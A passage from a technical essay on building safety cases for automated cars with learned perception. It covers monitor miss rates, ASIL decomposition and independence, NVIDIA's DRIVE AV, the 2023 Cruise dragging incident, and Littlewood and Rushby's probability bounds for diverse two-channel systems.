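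Each stage of AMLAS produces part of the argument and the evidence for it. AMLAS is mainly for components that learn from labelled examples, and Paterson and colleagues say they are not primarily concerned with generative models such as large language models.

### Miss rates per hazardous event

Engineers usually measure detectors image by image, but a safety case must establish how many dangerous encounters go undetected. Paterson and colleagues show how to relate the two for a component that recognises stop signs. They divide the acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles by the number of signs a car meets over that distance to get the permitted chance of missing any one sign. Since the camera captures each sign in many frames, the requirement for a single frame can be looser. In their example, the component must detect a sign within 80 metres in 95 per cent of frames.

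The conversion depends heavily on whether errors in successive frames are related. If they were independent, a component that misses 5 per cent of frames would miss ten in a row about once in ten trillion attempts. But a branch that hides the sign in one frame probably hides it in the next, so the true rate could be many orders of magnitude higher. Developers can find it only by testing whole encounters.

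False detections need the same treatment. The example allows a false stop sign in up to 1 per cent of frames. At that limit and ten frames a second, a car that reacted to every detection would brake for a nonexistent sign every ten seconds on average. The car must therefore wait until it has detected the sign in several frames, which delays braking.

SMIRK's rates per image are especially hard to interpret because, once the autoencoder has rejected an object, SMIRK ignores that object for the rest of the encounter. If the autoencoder rejected 3 per cent of images independently, a pedestrian in view for two seconds, or twenty images, would have an almost 50 per cent chance of being rejected at some point. Rejections probably come in clusters, so the real figure should be lower, but the published rates per image aren't enough to work out how much lower.

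Rates per image can also be misleading because of which detections are counted as false. With the autoencoder on, 533 false detections remained across all distances, and 512 of them involved children, nearly all more than 80 metres away. The detector had found these children but drawn the boxes around them badly, so braking would have been the right response.

### Detection delay

For a broken part, the fault-tolerant time interval starts when the part breaks. A misjudgement has no such obvious starting point, so it makes more sense to work backwards from the last moment the fallback can still prevent the harm. The alarm has to come early enough to switch controllers by then. At ten frames a second, a monitor that waits for three poor frames in a row takes at least 200 milliseconds after the first one, which is all the time BMW's safety goal allows for the entire switch-over.

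Borg and colleagues ran SMIRK through 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians. In every one, it gave the braking command as soon as the radar reported a collision course, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two of them. In one, the pedestrian started 15 metres away and the car slowed from 11 to 3.1 m/s before the impact. In the other, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car slowed only from 16 to 15.99 m/s.

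That last figure is odd because, at those speeds, the two should have taken about a second to meet, long enough for hard braking to make a large difference. The measured delay runs from the radar's report to the braking command, so it would not include a late report or slow brakes. A safety case should include a measurement of the whole delay, from when the hazard becomes visible to when the vehicle responds.

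Measured delays also aren't upper bounds, because a later delay could be longer than any measured so far. The longest time SMIRK's networks took to process an image was 52 milliseconds, within the 100 available. In the balancing machine of Nesti and colleagues, the slowest of 10,000 control cycles took 3.98 of the available 4 milliseconds, so an assessor would want to know whether the next million cycles would also finish in time.

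### Data that represents the operational design domain

AMLAS has four criteria for data. Relevant data comes from the kind of camera and surroundings the vehicle will have, so German road scenes need checking before anyone uses them for a car in Britain. Complete data covers the combinations of conditions, such as rain, fog and glare, that the operational design domain allows. Accurate data has correct labels, and balanced data has enough examples of each kind of object, including rare ones.

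Paterson and colleagues want the data for independent verification to over-represent difficult cases in order to expose weaknesses. This is sensible, but the miss rate measured on such data is not the miss rate on the road. To estimate the road rate, the developer also has to know how often each difficult case occurs in use.

The data for a monitor must also include many examples that should trigger it. SMIRK's developers used five geometric shapes to represent everything on a road that isn't a pedestrian. They included one, the cylinder, in the training data and found this essential for teaching the detector to tell people from shapes. The finished system rejected every shape in its tests, but this is weak evidence that it would reject dogs, bins or cardboard figures. Borg and colleagues note that a simulated scene contains only what someone has scripted.

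Formal verification can provide limited evidence about a learned component. The tool DeepCert, for example, can prove that simulated fog below a certain level never changes a network's classification of any image in a given set. The safety case must then show that the simulated fog resembles real fog and that the images are typical. Paterson and colleagues say such proofs are not yet practical for networks as large as many used in industry.

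### Checks after each retraining

Retraining the AI component affects the physical rule least, since only the rule's premises need rechecking. For the other two triggers, the old miss rate no longer applies, even if the monitor is unchanged, because retraining changes which inputs the AI component misjudges. A learned confidence value needs a new threshold after every change to the network, which Bloomfield and colleagues think may be impractical for some applications.

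AMLAS requires developers to repeat the deployment stage for every update. This applies even if they only convert a network to run on the car's computer, because the conversion often stores the weights less precisely and can make the network less accurate. The Adelard templates add tests that compare the new version with the old one, and suggest releasing it to a few vehicles first. Several versions may then be in use at the same time for a while, and the safety case has to cover all of them.

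Yang and Wang recommend retraining the detector on the failures that the monitor has caught. This should improve the detector, but it removes the kinds of failure that the monitor is good at catching and leaves those it can't detect, such as the pedestrian labelled as a statue. After a few rounds of retraining, the monitor may well catch a smaller share of the remaining failures, so a catch rate measured before the first round would be too high.

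## Evidence that the monitor is independent and the fallback is safe

A catch rate measured in tests holds on the road only if the monitor keeps working while the AI controller fails. The AI software might delay or disable the monitor, or low sun might blind both at once. Even a prompt alarm helps only if the fallback controller then acts safely.

### Splitting an ASIL D requirement

Suppose the safety goal that a car must not drive into an obstacle has ASIL D. Developing a large neural network to that grade is hardly realistic, but ISO 26262 offers a way round the problem called ASIL decomposition. Engineers replace the requirement with two redundant ones, each sufficient to achieve the safety goal, and assign them to independent parts of the design. An ASIL D requirement can become two at ASIL B, one at C and one at A, or one at D and one at QM. Switch-over designs use the split into D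 and QM:

- The AI controller must not steer the car into an obstacle (QM).
- The switch-over path must keep the car from hitting an obstacle, whatever the AI controller commands (ASIL D).

Decomposition lets the company retrain the AI controller under ordinary quality management. The switch-over path, however, has to achieve the safety goal without help from the AI controller, so ASIL D applies to the monitor, the fallback controller, and the sensors and perception software they rely on, as well as to the switch-over logic. A small, model-checked piece of logic can meet ASIL D. But if the monitor needs a neural network to find pedestrians, the company still has to show that a neural network meets ASIL D.

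The split also depends on the two parts being sufficiently independent. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) explains that if they are not, both requirements keep the original grade. The AI controller would then need ASIL D, and a proof about the switch-over logic would not change that.

### Freedom from interference

Two parts of a system can fail together because a fault in one spreads to the other (a cascading failure) or because one event disables both (a common-cause failure). Freedom from interference means that no cascading failure can violate a safety goal. Embitel's *How Important Is Dependent Failure Analysis in ISO 26262* notes that it does not cover common-cause failures. Independence requires the absence of both kinds of failure.

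Part 9 of ISO 26262 (ISO, 2018) requires only freedom from interference when software of different grades shares a computer, but it requires full independence for decomposition. Showing that the AI software can't corrupt the monitor is therefore only part of the evidence that decomposition requires.

Software can interfere with other software through memory, timing or communication.

The AI software might overwrite a value that the switch-over logic uses, such as the measured gap to an obstacle. A memory protection unit, a circuit that blocks writes outside a program's own area of memory, can prevent this. The evidence is a review of the unit's configuration, plus tests that attempt forbidden writes.

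A large network can occupy the processor, or the channel to shared memory, for so long that the switch-over logic runs late. Giving the logic its own processor core doesn't fully prevent this if the cores share a memory channel. Engineers can reserve time for the logic and add a watchdog, a timer that triggers the fallback if the logic doesn't run on time. They should measure the delay with the network running at full load, because measurements on an idle computer would underestimate it.

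Messages can arrive late, twice, in the wrong order or not at all, and the AI software might send the brakes a command that looks as if it came from the switch. Counters, checksums and sender identities let the receiver detect these faults and reject bad messages. BMW's model relied on built-in checks of this kind when it treated a corrupted message as missing. Engineers can test the checks by injecting each kind of fault and observing the receiver's response.

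Separation kernels, small operating-system cores that keep programs apart, are one of the few components for which formal verification can supply this evidence directly. The proof still depends on the hardware behaving as the kernel's designers assumed.

### Common causes in an AI design

In a dependent-failure analysis, engineers take each pair of parts that the safety case treats as independent and look for single events that could make both fail. They consider shared hardware and inputs, the surrounding environment, and mistakes that the same people or tools could introduce into both parts. The analysis is slow because engineers must examine every sub-part of the design, as Analog Devices' *Freedom from Interference Control of Mixed ASIL Criticalities* notes.

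AI designs invite several common causes:

| Shared item | How both parts can fail | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras | Glare or dirt hides the same pedestrian from the AI controller and the monitor. | The monitor has a different kind of sensor, and tests count how often both miss the same object. |
| Processor | A fault in the chip, its clock or its power supply stops both. | The switch-over path has its own processor and power supply, or tests show that a fallback elsewhere takes over when the shared chip dies. |
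| Training data | Neither network has learned to recognise the same kind of pedestrian. | Records show where each data set came from, and tests include cases missing from both. A monitor without machine learning avoids the problem. |
| Map | Both trust the same wrong lane edge. | The monitor checks the map against its sensors, and tests include deliberate map errors. |

A small amount of dependence between the AI controller and the monitor can cancel most of the benefit of having a monitor. Suppose each overlooks one pedestrian in 1,000. If their misses are unrelated, both overlook the same pedestrian one time in a million. If 5 per cent of the misses have a shared cause, both do so about one time in 20,000, which is fifty times as often.

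Separate cameras and training data make the monitor and the component it checks less likely to miss the same pedestrian, but can't rule it out, because a half-hidden pedestrian in dark clothes is hard for any network to detect. The most convincing evidence is therefore a count of joint misses when both are tested on the same encounters. Showing that the joint miss rate is below one in a million with 95 per cent confidence would take about three million realistic pedestrian encounters without a joint miss, which is more than most developers will have.

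ISO 26262 does not fully cover this problem, because two networks that fail to detect the same pedestrian may share a functional insufficiency without any malfunction. The 2019 paper on ASIL decomposition proposes extending dependent-failure analysis to functional insufficiencies. A safety case for an AI controller needs that extension, because two networks could pass as independent in an analysis limited to malfunctions even if they share most of their insufficiencies.

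### A design with three fault-containment regions

Mehmed, Steiner and Čaušević, in *Formal Verification of an Approach for Systematic False Positive Mitigation*, describe a monitor whose separation is explicit. They divide an automated driving system into three fault-containment regions, built so that a fault inside one cannot spread to the others:

1. The main controller processes sensor data, works out where there is free space, and plans a trajectory. It may fail in any way at all.
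2. The monitor's perception processes its own sensor data and works out the free space separately.
3. The checker passes the trajectory to the brakes and steering only if all of it lies inside the monitor's free space. Otherwise it sends nothing, and a backup system takes over.

Mehmed and colleagues assume that the checker can be an ASIL D component that produces no output if it fails. This is plausible for a component that only compares a path with an area. But the ASIL D requirement in a decomposition is to stop unsafe trajectories, and the checker can't do that if the monitor's perception reports an occupied space as free. Mehmed and colleagues leave such missed alarms out of scope and suggest diverse designs, ASIL decomposition and certification as remedies. Decomposition itself requires independence, so citing it as evidence of independence would be circular unless the developer has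 shown independence some other way.

Their own work is on false alarms. The monitor's perception is simpler and less precise, so it may draw a larger box around a parked car and reject a safe path past it. Braking in response could cause a rear-end collision. To prevent this, the monitor sends its free space to the main controller, which then plans only within the area that both classify as free. This area can never extend beyond the main controller's own free space, so a faulty monitor can't lead a working controller into an obstacle it has detected.

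The extra channel connects two regions that are supposed to be separate, so it needs evidence of freedom from interference. Data flows from the monitor to the main controller, so a faulty main controller can't corrupt the monitor through the channel, provided the hardware makes it one-way.

Mehmed and colleagues verified the design by *k*-induction, which works like the induction in the collision proofs but uses the previous *k* steps instead of one. An expert built the model and the proof in less than a month, and a laptop checks the proof in seconds.

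In the model, the car follows the trajectory that a faultless system would choose, follows another trajectory that has passed the check, or receives no trajectory and switches to the backup. False alarms can't occur while both the controller and the monitor are working. This assumes that their free spaces always overlap enough for a usable path. In a narrow street, a cautious monitor might not leave enough overlap.

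The proof also assumes that at most one region fails at a time. If low sun hides a pedestrian from both the main controller and the monitor, the theorem doesn't apply. The safety case therefore still has to show, separately from the proof, that the regions are independent. The formal model states this assumption in a few lines of code, where an assessor can easily find it.

### NVIDIA DRIVE AV in the Mercedes-Benz CLA

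NVIDIA describes DRIVE AV, a current production design, as an end-to-end AI stack that turns sensor data directly into a driving path, with a classical safety stack running in parallel. The Mercedes-Benz CLA uses it for MB.Drive Assist Pro, a Level 2 system, so the human driver must keep watching the road and remains legally responsible. La Rocco's *MB.Drive Assist Pro in Berlin* reports that Mercedes had launched the system in China and North America by October 2026 and planned to bring it to Stuttgart and Munich at the end of the year.

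The classical stack matters because engineers can't check an end-to-end model part by part. Marco Pavone, who leads autonomous-vehicle research at NVIDIA, said when the company launched its Halos safety system that end-to-end designs "preclude traditional compositional design and verification".

NVIDIA has given differing public accounts of how the car chooses between the stacks. TechInformed's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang unveils autonomous vehicle and robotics push* (2026) quotes the chief executive as saying that a "policy and safety evaluator" returns control to the simpler stack when confidence is low. RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026) instead reports, from a demonstration by an NVIDIA vice-president, that the car picks the safest and most comfortable path, which is usually the AI's.

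Both descriptions may be simplifications of the same mechanism, but they would need different proofs. A proof for a confidence trigger would assume that the AI stack is seldom confident and wrong. If the selector instead chooses between paths, an assessor would need to know how it measures safety and how much safety it can give up for comfort.

The public evidence on independence is also mixed. Kani, in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, says the two stacks provide redundancy across sensing, planning and execution. RoboHorizon reports that the whole system runs on a single Orin chip, without lidar or high-definition maps. The shared chip is a common cause of failure for the two stacks, although omitting the maps removes another.

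The certificates that NVIDIA lists partly address the concern about the shared chip. The operating system conforms to ASIL D. The Orin chip meets the ASIL D requirements for systematic faults, but only the ASIL B requirements for random hardware faults. Decomposition does not relax the standard's numerical targets for random faults, so an ASIL D function needs further protection outside the chip. The Orin board and the combined system have passed a concept-stage assessment against ASIL D, which comes before the assessment of a finished product. None of the listed certificates covers the end-to-end model.

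NVIDIA says that it applies dependent-failure analysis, but its public documents contain no results from it. They also leave out several facts that an assessor would need:

- whether the two stacks use the same cameras and training data
- whether the evaluator runs separately from the AI stack
- which ASIL applies to each stack
- how often the evaluator fails to reject an unsafe path

Companies rarely publish such details, and NVIDIA may well have shown them to its assessors. For now, an attentive driver provides another fallback. But NVIDIA intends to use the same platform for Level 4, where nobody in the car has to watch the road, so the independence of the stacks will matter much more.

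### Choosing a safe state

The fallback controller has to take over wherever the AI controller leaves the vehicle, which might be in the middle of a junction, on a railway crossing or in the fast lane of a motorway in fog. A proof about the recoverable region can show that the fallback avoids the collisions included in the model, but not that the car will stop somewhere safe.

Developers often call the end state a minimal risk condition. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, warns that the name is misleading, because the condition is a stable stop meant to reduce crash risk, and the remaining risk may not be minimal.

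Cruise, a robotaxi company controlled by General Motors, had a graded set of responses to malfunctions. A filing by Cruise (2024) to California's utilities regulator lists five levels:

1. Carry on until the end of the shift.
2. Return to the depot under stricter driving limits.
3. Pull over at the side of the road.
4. Let the secondary driving system slow the car gradually and steer it away from places such as junctions.
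5. Stop quickly in the lane.

Several levels of fallback are better than a single response, but which level a car can use depends on how much driving ability it has left. A car that has lost nearly all of that ability must stop in its lane even if a lorry is close behind.

Braking can cause harm too. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024), which covers 1,194 cars, describes unexpected hard braking when vehicles or cyclists approached quickly from behind. It identifies eight collisions between June 2021 and October 2023 that might be related. Cruise disagreed with the regulator's conclusion that a recall was necessary, and said its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers. Still, the collisions are a reason to question safety cases that assume nobody will run into the car from behind.

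### The Cruise crash of October 2023

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car's fallback manoeuvre injured a pedestrian. A human driver had hit her and thrown her into the Cruise car's path. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then began the manoeuvre and drove on with her trapped underneath.

Cruise's filing includes a redacted analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy that the company hired. Koopman advises readers to assume that it presents Cruise in the most favourable light, but its timeline is detailed:

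| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −0.78 | The pedestrian lands in the car's lane. |
| −0.25 | The car's software commands braking and steering. |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph. |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop. |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over. |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in the wheels' rotation puts the car in a degraded state, which makes it stop. |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. |

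Two errors led the car to move again. Just before the impact, its lidar detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, so the collision-detection system placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. After a frontal impact, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed there, whereas its rules for a side impact required it to stop in the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled a lane edge, so the software searched for another place to stop.

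Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the incident. The rule that selected the manoeuvre worked as designed on a false input, so a formal proof of that rule would have succeeded. The false input came partly from the object tracking that the car used for driving, so the choice of fallback manoeuvre depended on the same perception that had just lost the pedestrian.

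After a collision, Cruise's software treated any unidentified object as a possible pedestrian. It made no equally cautious assumption about where the object was, although a camera on the left side of the car showed the woman's legs throughout.

A much simpler check ended the dragging. The pedestrian's body was resisting the car, so one wheel turned by a different amount from the others, and the software classified this as a problem with the vehicle. According to Koopman, the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. The wheel sensors helped because they did not depend on the lidar or the tracking software, but the check did not trigger until four seconds after the manoeuvre began.

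Koopman argues that the car should have waited for its remote operators, who connected within five seconds, by which time it was already pulling over. He suggests that earlier criticism of stranded robotaxis blocking traffic may have led designers to make the cars move quickly. He also recommends that a car shouldn't move after a collision until the position of everyone nearby, including anyone underneath it, is known.

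A simpler version of this rule would keep the car still after any contact until a person releases it. Engineers could prove that the switch-over logic obeys such a rule. The rule would have prevented the dragging, because the car did detect the impact. It would need exceptions, for example on a railway crossing, and the operators would need a view that shows whether anyone is under the car.

Cruise changed the software so that the car would have stayed still in these circumstances. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that the defect could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The company's cars had driven just over five million miles by then. At those rates, the chance of at least one such collision over that distance was about 5 to 39 per cent, so a clean driving record would have been weak evidence that the fallback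 was safe. Developers have to look for such cases deliberately, by starting the fallback in simulators and on test tracks from the worst situations the AI controller could leave it in, including with a dummy under the car.

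## How far a proof lowers the estimated risk

A proof either holds or it doesn't, whereas safety targets are usually rates, such as collisions per hour of driving. There are at least two ways to connect them. One is to prove that no collision can happen while certain premises are true, and then limit how often each premise may be false. The other is to estimate the probability that the verified part is flawed despite its proof, and multiply that probability by the unverified part's failure rate.

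### A permitted failure probability for each encounter

Krook and colleagues use the first method for an automated car that must not hit pedestrians. Their targets, which they base on Swedish accident data, tolerate slow impacts more often than fast ones:

| Impact speed | Minimum mean time between impacts |
|---|---|
| Below 10 km/h | 100,000 hours |
| 10–20 km/h | 1 million hours |
| 20–30 km/h | 10 million hours |
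| 30–40 km/h | 100 million hours |
| Above 40 km/h | 1 billion hours |

The other input is how often a pedestrian appears in the road. Krook and colleagues assume once in 1,000 hours on urban roads at 50 km/h, and once in a million hours on highways at the same speed. For the slowest impacts on the urban road, the permitted probability of an impact per encounter is 1,000 / 100,000 = 0.01.

### Four models and one proof

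The proof ignores this probability and aims at a stricter guarantee, that there are no impacts with pedestrians at all. In temporal logic this is G (not *collision*). It relies on four models:

| Model | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| M1, planning | not *safe* → *a*ʳᵉᑫ = *a*ᵐⁱⁿ | If the car might otherwise become unable to stop before the pedestrian, it requests the hardest possible braking. |
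| M2, environment | *v* ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ *v*ₚ ≤ 10 | The car does not reverse, and the pedestrian's sideways speed stays between 0 and 10. |
| M3, sensing | (*x*ₚ ≤ *range* → *x̂*ₚ − *x*ₚ ≤ *ε*) and (*x*ₚ ≥ *x* → *x̂*ₚ ≥ *x*) | Within sensor range, the estimated position is at most *ε* further along the road than the true one. If the pedestrian is ahead of the car, so is the estimate. |
| M4, acting | *a*ᵐⁱⁿ ≤ *a*ʳᵉᑫ ≤ *a*ᵐᵃˣ → *a* ≤ *a*ʳᵉᑫ + *δ* | The car's true acceleration exceeds a feasible request by at most *δ*. |

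Here *x*, *v* and *a* are the car's position, speed and acceleration, *x*ₚ and *x̂*ₚ are the pedestrian's true and estimated positions, and *v*ₚ is the pedestrian's sideways speed. M1 works like switch-over logic, since it leaves the choice of acceleration open until *safe* becomes false. M3 and M4 mostly limit errors in the dangerous direction, so they allow the sensors to report a pedestrian as closer than they are and the brakes to slow the car more than requested.

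The safety case then runs from the general claim down to the evidence:

1. The car is safe with respect to pedestrians because the mean time between collisions is high enough.
2. For impacts below 10 km/h, that means at least 100,000 hours.
3. On the urban road, the probability of such an impact must therefore be at most 0.01 per encounter.
4. A machine-checked proof shows that no impact can happen while all four models hold.
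5. Tests and other evidence show that sensing, planning and acting violate their models with probabilities that add up to no more than 0.01.
6. The environment model holds. This is an assumption.

A developer might allow 0.008 for sensing, 0.0015 for acting and 0.0005 for planning. Krook and colleagues choose their own shares arbitrarily. Adding the shares is valid because the probability that at least one model fails cannot exceed the sum of the separate probabilities. This holds even if the failures are related, for instance because heavy rain affects both the cameras and the brakes.

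This split also saves work. Developers can check much of the sensing model on recorded data before the rest of the car exists, and the recordings remain useful when the planning software changes. Krook and colleagues assume that a proof exists, rather than carrying one out, to show where it would fit. They call for case studies of complex systems.

### What the 0.01 leaves out

The environment model, M2, has no share of the 0.01 and no evidence to support it. Krook and colleagues say that developers must validate it for the roads the car will use, but their argument does not cover that validation. If pedestrians exceeded the speed limit in M2 in one encounter in a hundred, that would use up the whole allowance even if no sensor failed. It would be better to give M2 a share, like the other models.

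Another difficulty is that the permitted probability of 0.01 applies only to the slowest impacts. For impacts above 40 km/h on the same road, it is 1,000 / 1,000,000,000, or one in a million. Krook and colleagues say an analogous argument supports each of the other targets. But the proof doesn't cover impact speed once a model has failed, and a car that never detects a pedestrian may well hit them at full speed. Unless the developer can show that violations nearly always lead to slow impacts, the shares must add up to at most one in a million, a limit ten thousand times stricter than 0.01.

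*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) describes an alternative that includes detection probabilities in the verified model. It divides possible situations into bins and uses test data to estimate a range for the detection probability in each. If every range contains the true value, the verified model can't overstate the system's safety, and the method bounds the chance that some range is wrong. Detection in this model depends only on the present state and random noise. If a branch hides a pedestrian for two seconds, the state would therefore have to include the branch, or the missed frames would be modelled as independent errors.

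### When one channel may be perfect

The second method comes from nuclear power. Britain's Sizewell B reactor has two protection systems, either of which can shut it down. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody thought it plausible to claim that it was free of faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so somebody might reasonably claim that it has no design faults. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) worked out how far such a claim lowers the estimated risk.

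They call a channel perfect if it will never fail, however long it is in use. An assessor can't be certain of this, so the channel has a probability of imperfection. Let *p*_A be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a demand, meaning an occasion when the system has to act, and let *p*_B be the probability that the simple channel B is imperfect. There are four cases:

| | B is perfect | B is imperfect |
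|---|---|---|
| A works | The system works. | The system works. |
| A fails | The system works, because B does. | The system may fail. |

Only the last case can lead to a failure, so:

*P*(system fails) ≤ *P*(A fails and B is imperfect) = *p*_A × *p*_B

The inequality rests on the cautious assumption that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. The two probabilities can be multiplied because B's imperfection is a fixed property of B, not an event on a particular demand. Once *p*_A is known, learning that B is imperfect doesn't change the chance that A fails on a given demand. If A fails on one demand in 1,000 and B has a 1 per cent probability of imperfection, the probability that the system fails on a given demand is at most 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or one in 100,000.

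An assessor cannot validly multiply two ordinary failure probabilities, because a demand that is hard for one channel is often hard for the other. The assessor would also need to know how strongly the difficulties are related, which is rarely possible. A proof helps here because it applies to easy and hard demands alike.

### Monitors and false alarms

At Sizewell B, either channel can make the reactor safe by itself. In a switch-over design, the AI controller drives and the monitor can only raise an alarm, so Littlewood and Rushby adapt the bound. The rate of undetected failures is then at most the AI controller's failure rate times the monitor's probability of imperfection. If the AI controller gives a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours and the monitor's probability of imperfection is 0.01, an undetected dangerous command occurs at most once in 100,000 hours on average. The bound covers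 only the alarm, so the risk that the fallback controller fails to respond safely needs its own estimate.

False alarms depend on the monitor alone. Their rate is at most the probability that the monitor is imperfect with respect to false alarms, multiplied by the rate at which an imperfect monitor would raise them. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that a probability of imperfection of one in 1,000 is very useful against missed alarms. Where a false alarm is dangerous, they think the probability may have to be one in a million, because a false alarm can cause harm without the main controller failing first. If tests show that even an imperfect monitor would rarely raise false alarms, a probability of about one in 1,000 can be enough.

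Such an alarm contributed to an emergency on American Airlines Flight 903 in May 1997. The pilots were trying to recover an Airbus A300 from a series of stalls when a monitor wrongly registered a failure of the aircraft's data link. The monitor worked exactly as its designers had specified, treating any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as impossible, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast. The automatic reset that followed temporarily blanked the pilots' main instruments.

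In February 2005, two engines on an Airbus A340 stopped for lack of fuel although other tanks held plenty. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning computer passed on its alarm only if both main fuel computers had failed, and the system still rated one of the faulty computers as healthy. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably added this condition to avoid false alarms. They recommend that monitors check properties taken directly from the safety case, such as how fuel is distributed between the tanks.

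### Why shared sensing defeats the bound

A channel is perfect if it never fails in a way that matters for safety, whatever its specification says. Perfection also covers the channel's whole design, including its sensors. A proof that the switch-over logic follows its specification is therefore evidence for perfection but can't establish it.

This makes the bound hard to use when the monitor relies on machine learning. If the monitor's neural network overlooks one pedestrian in 1,000, the monitor is known to be imperfect. Its probability of imperfection is therefore 1, and the bound equals the failure rate of the AI controller, as if there were no monitor. The monitor may still prevent many collisions, but the bound does not account for them. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, set out the view that nobody can assure the accuracy of a world model built by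 learned perception.

An assessor could instead treat the monitor's logic as possibly perfect and count sensing errors separately. Littlewood and Rushby provide for this with an extra term:

rate of undetected failures ≤ *M* + *F*_A × *P*_B

*M* is the rate of failures caused by anything the two channels share, *F*_A is the rate of the AI controller's other failures, and *P*_B is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, leaving aside the shared parts. If low sun hides a pedestrian from both channels once in 10,000 hours, the figures from the earlier example give a bound of 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00011 per hour. A flawless monitor would lower this bound by only about 9 per cent, to 0.0001. Spending money on a different kind of sensor would therefore reduce this car's risk far more than spending it on a better proof.

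### Dependent beliefs

The basic bound treats both probabilities as known, but an assessor can only estimate them, and the estimates may be linked. Suppose that the assessor is unsure how careful the developers were:

| | A fails | B is imperfect | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful developers | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.0000001 |
| Careless developers | 0.0019 | 0.019 | 0.0000361 |
| Average, if both are equally likely | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.0000181 |

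Multiplying the two averages gives 0.00001, but the correct figure is the average of the products, which is nearly twice as high.

Littlewood and Rushby argue that a link like this must come from doubts about something common to both channels, such as the requirements. They set aside a probability *C* for such causes and assume that the system always fails if one is present. The estimate then becomes roughly *C* + *P*_A × *P*_B. They suggest 0.00001 for *C*, based on a limit that British nuclear guidance sets on claims about common causes. If *P*_A is 0.001 and *P*_B is 0.01, the total is 0.00002. Reducing *P*_B, B's probability of imperfection, a hundredfold to 0.0001 lowers the total only to 0.0000101, and a better proof beyond that makes almost no difference. A car whose channels share cameras or a processor would need a much larger *C*.

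Littlewood and Povyakalo later found a way to avoid judging the link, which they summarised as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If an assessor is 95 per cent sure that A fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000, and 90 per cent sure that B's probability of imperfection is below one in 10,000, they can be at least 85 per cent sure that the system fails on fewer than one demand in 100 million. The result puts no limit on how often the system fails in the remaining 15 per cent, which is a serious problem for anyone who needs an average failure rate.

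*Modelling the probability of failure on demand* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) shows how serious an assessor's remaining doubt can be. In one example, the assessor is 95 per cent sure that A fails on fewer than one demand in 100,000 and 95 per cent sure that B's probability of falling short is below 1 per cent. The guaranteed upper bound on the average failure probability is about 0.05, because the assessor's doubts leave open a 5 per cent chance that the system always fails. If the assessor is also certain that A's failure probability is at most 0.001 and B's probability of falling short is at most 0.1, the bound falls to about 0.000005.

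### Nearly perfect channels

The same work replaces perfection with "quasi-perfection", which means a failure probability below some tiny number *ε*. A reactor protection system might face 100 demands in its lifetime. If it fails on fewer than one in 10,000, it has about a 99 per cent chance of never failing, which is as good as perfection for most purposes. The bound becomes:

*P*(system fails) ≤ *ε* × (1 − *p*_B) + *p*_A × *p*_B

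where *p*_B is now the probability that B is not quasi-perfect. Setting *ε* to zero gives the original bound.

Claiming quasi-perfection instead of perfection lets successful tests raise confidence further. No number of tests can distinguish a perfect program from one that fails once in a trillion demands, so in a cautious analysis confidence in perfection soon stops growing. In one illustration by Zhao and colleagues, the assessor starts with about a 22 per cent probability that B is perfect. After ten million demands without a failure, the bound on the probability that B is imperfect is still 0.76. With *ε* set at one in a million, the same tests reduce the bound on the probability that B is not quasi-perfect to 0.00014. After only 100,000 demands, that bound is 0.74, so the benefit requires a very large number of tests.

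Quasi-perfection doesn't give a learned monitor a very low bound on risk. If the monitor overlooks one pedestrian in 1,000, *ε* must be at least 0.001, so the bound can't be lower than about 0.001.

A reviewer of Zhao and colleagues' work doubted that assessors who face legal consequences would be any more willing to state a few probabilities than a complete distribution. Zhao and colleagues reply that their method at least makes the task much simpler, and that an assessor who can't supply even these figures should refuse. That seems right, but it means the method can't produce confidence that the assessor doesn't already have some grounds for.

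### Rushby's hazards

How small can the probability of imperfection be for verified logic? Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, lists three hazards that could make a formally verified program fail anyway:

1. **The requirements are wrong.** This seems to be the main source of failure in safety-critical systems.
2. **The formal statements don't match the requirements or the program.** They may contradict each other, which makes the proof vacuous. They may say something other than what the engineers meant, or leave a gap, for instance between the verified model and the code that runs.
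3. **The verification tool is unsound.** It might accept a false theorem.

Rushby leaves wrong requirements out of his estimate because they are errors in the safety case itself and cast doubt on much more than the software. Engineers can rule out contradictions by technical means. Of the remaining problems, he considers wrong formal statements the greatest concern, followed by gaps and, far behind, unsound tools, which people outside the field tend to worry about most. Every major verification system has had flaws, but he knows of no false result that was later used in a larger project.

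For a channel that needs a probability of imperfection of about 0.0001, Rushby suggests that careful work could justify roughly 0.0001 for wrong formal statements, a similar figure for gaps, and 0.00001 for the tool. These add up to about 0.00021, roughly twice the target, so they are best read as orders of magnitude. He bases them on his experience, not on a count of verified programs that later failed.

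BMW's project fits his ranking. The team had trouble with badly worded properties, and its model left out the control units' separate clocks, but nobody reported an error in NuSMV. Since the search also covered only 0.7 seconds of modelled time, a probability of 0.01 for the logic would be much easier to defend than 0.0001. Littlewood and Rushby use 0.01 in their example and admit that nobody has experience of assessing such probabilities.

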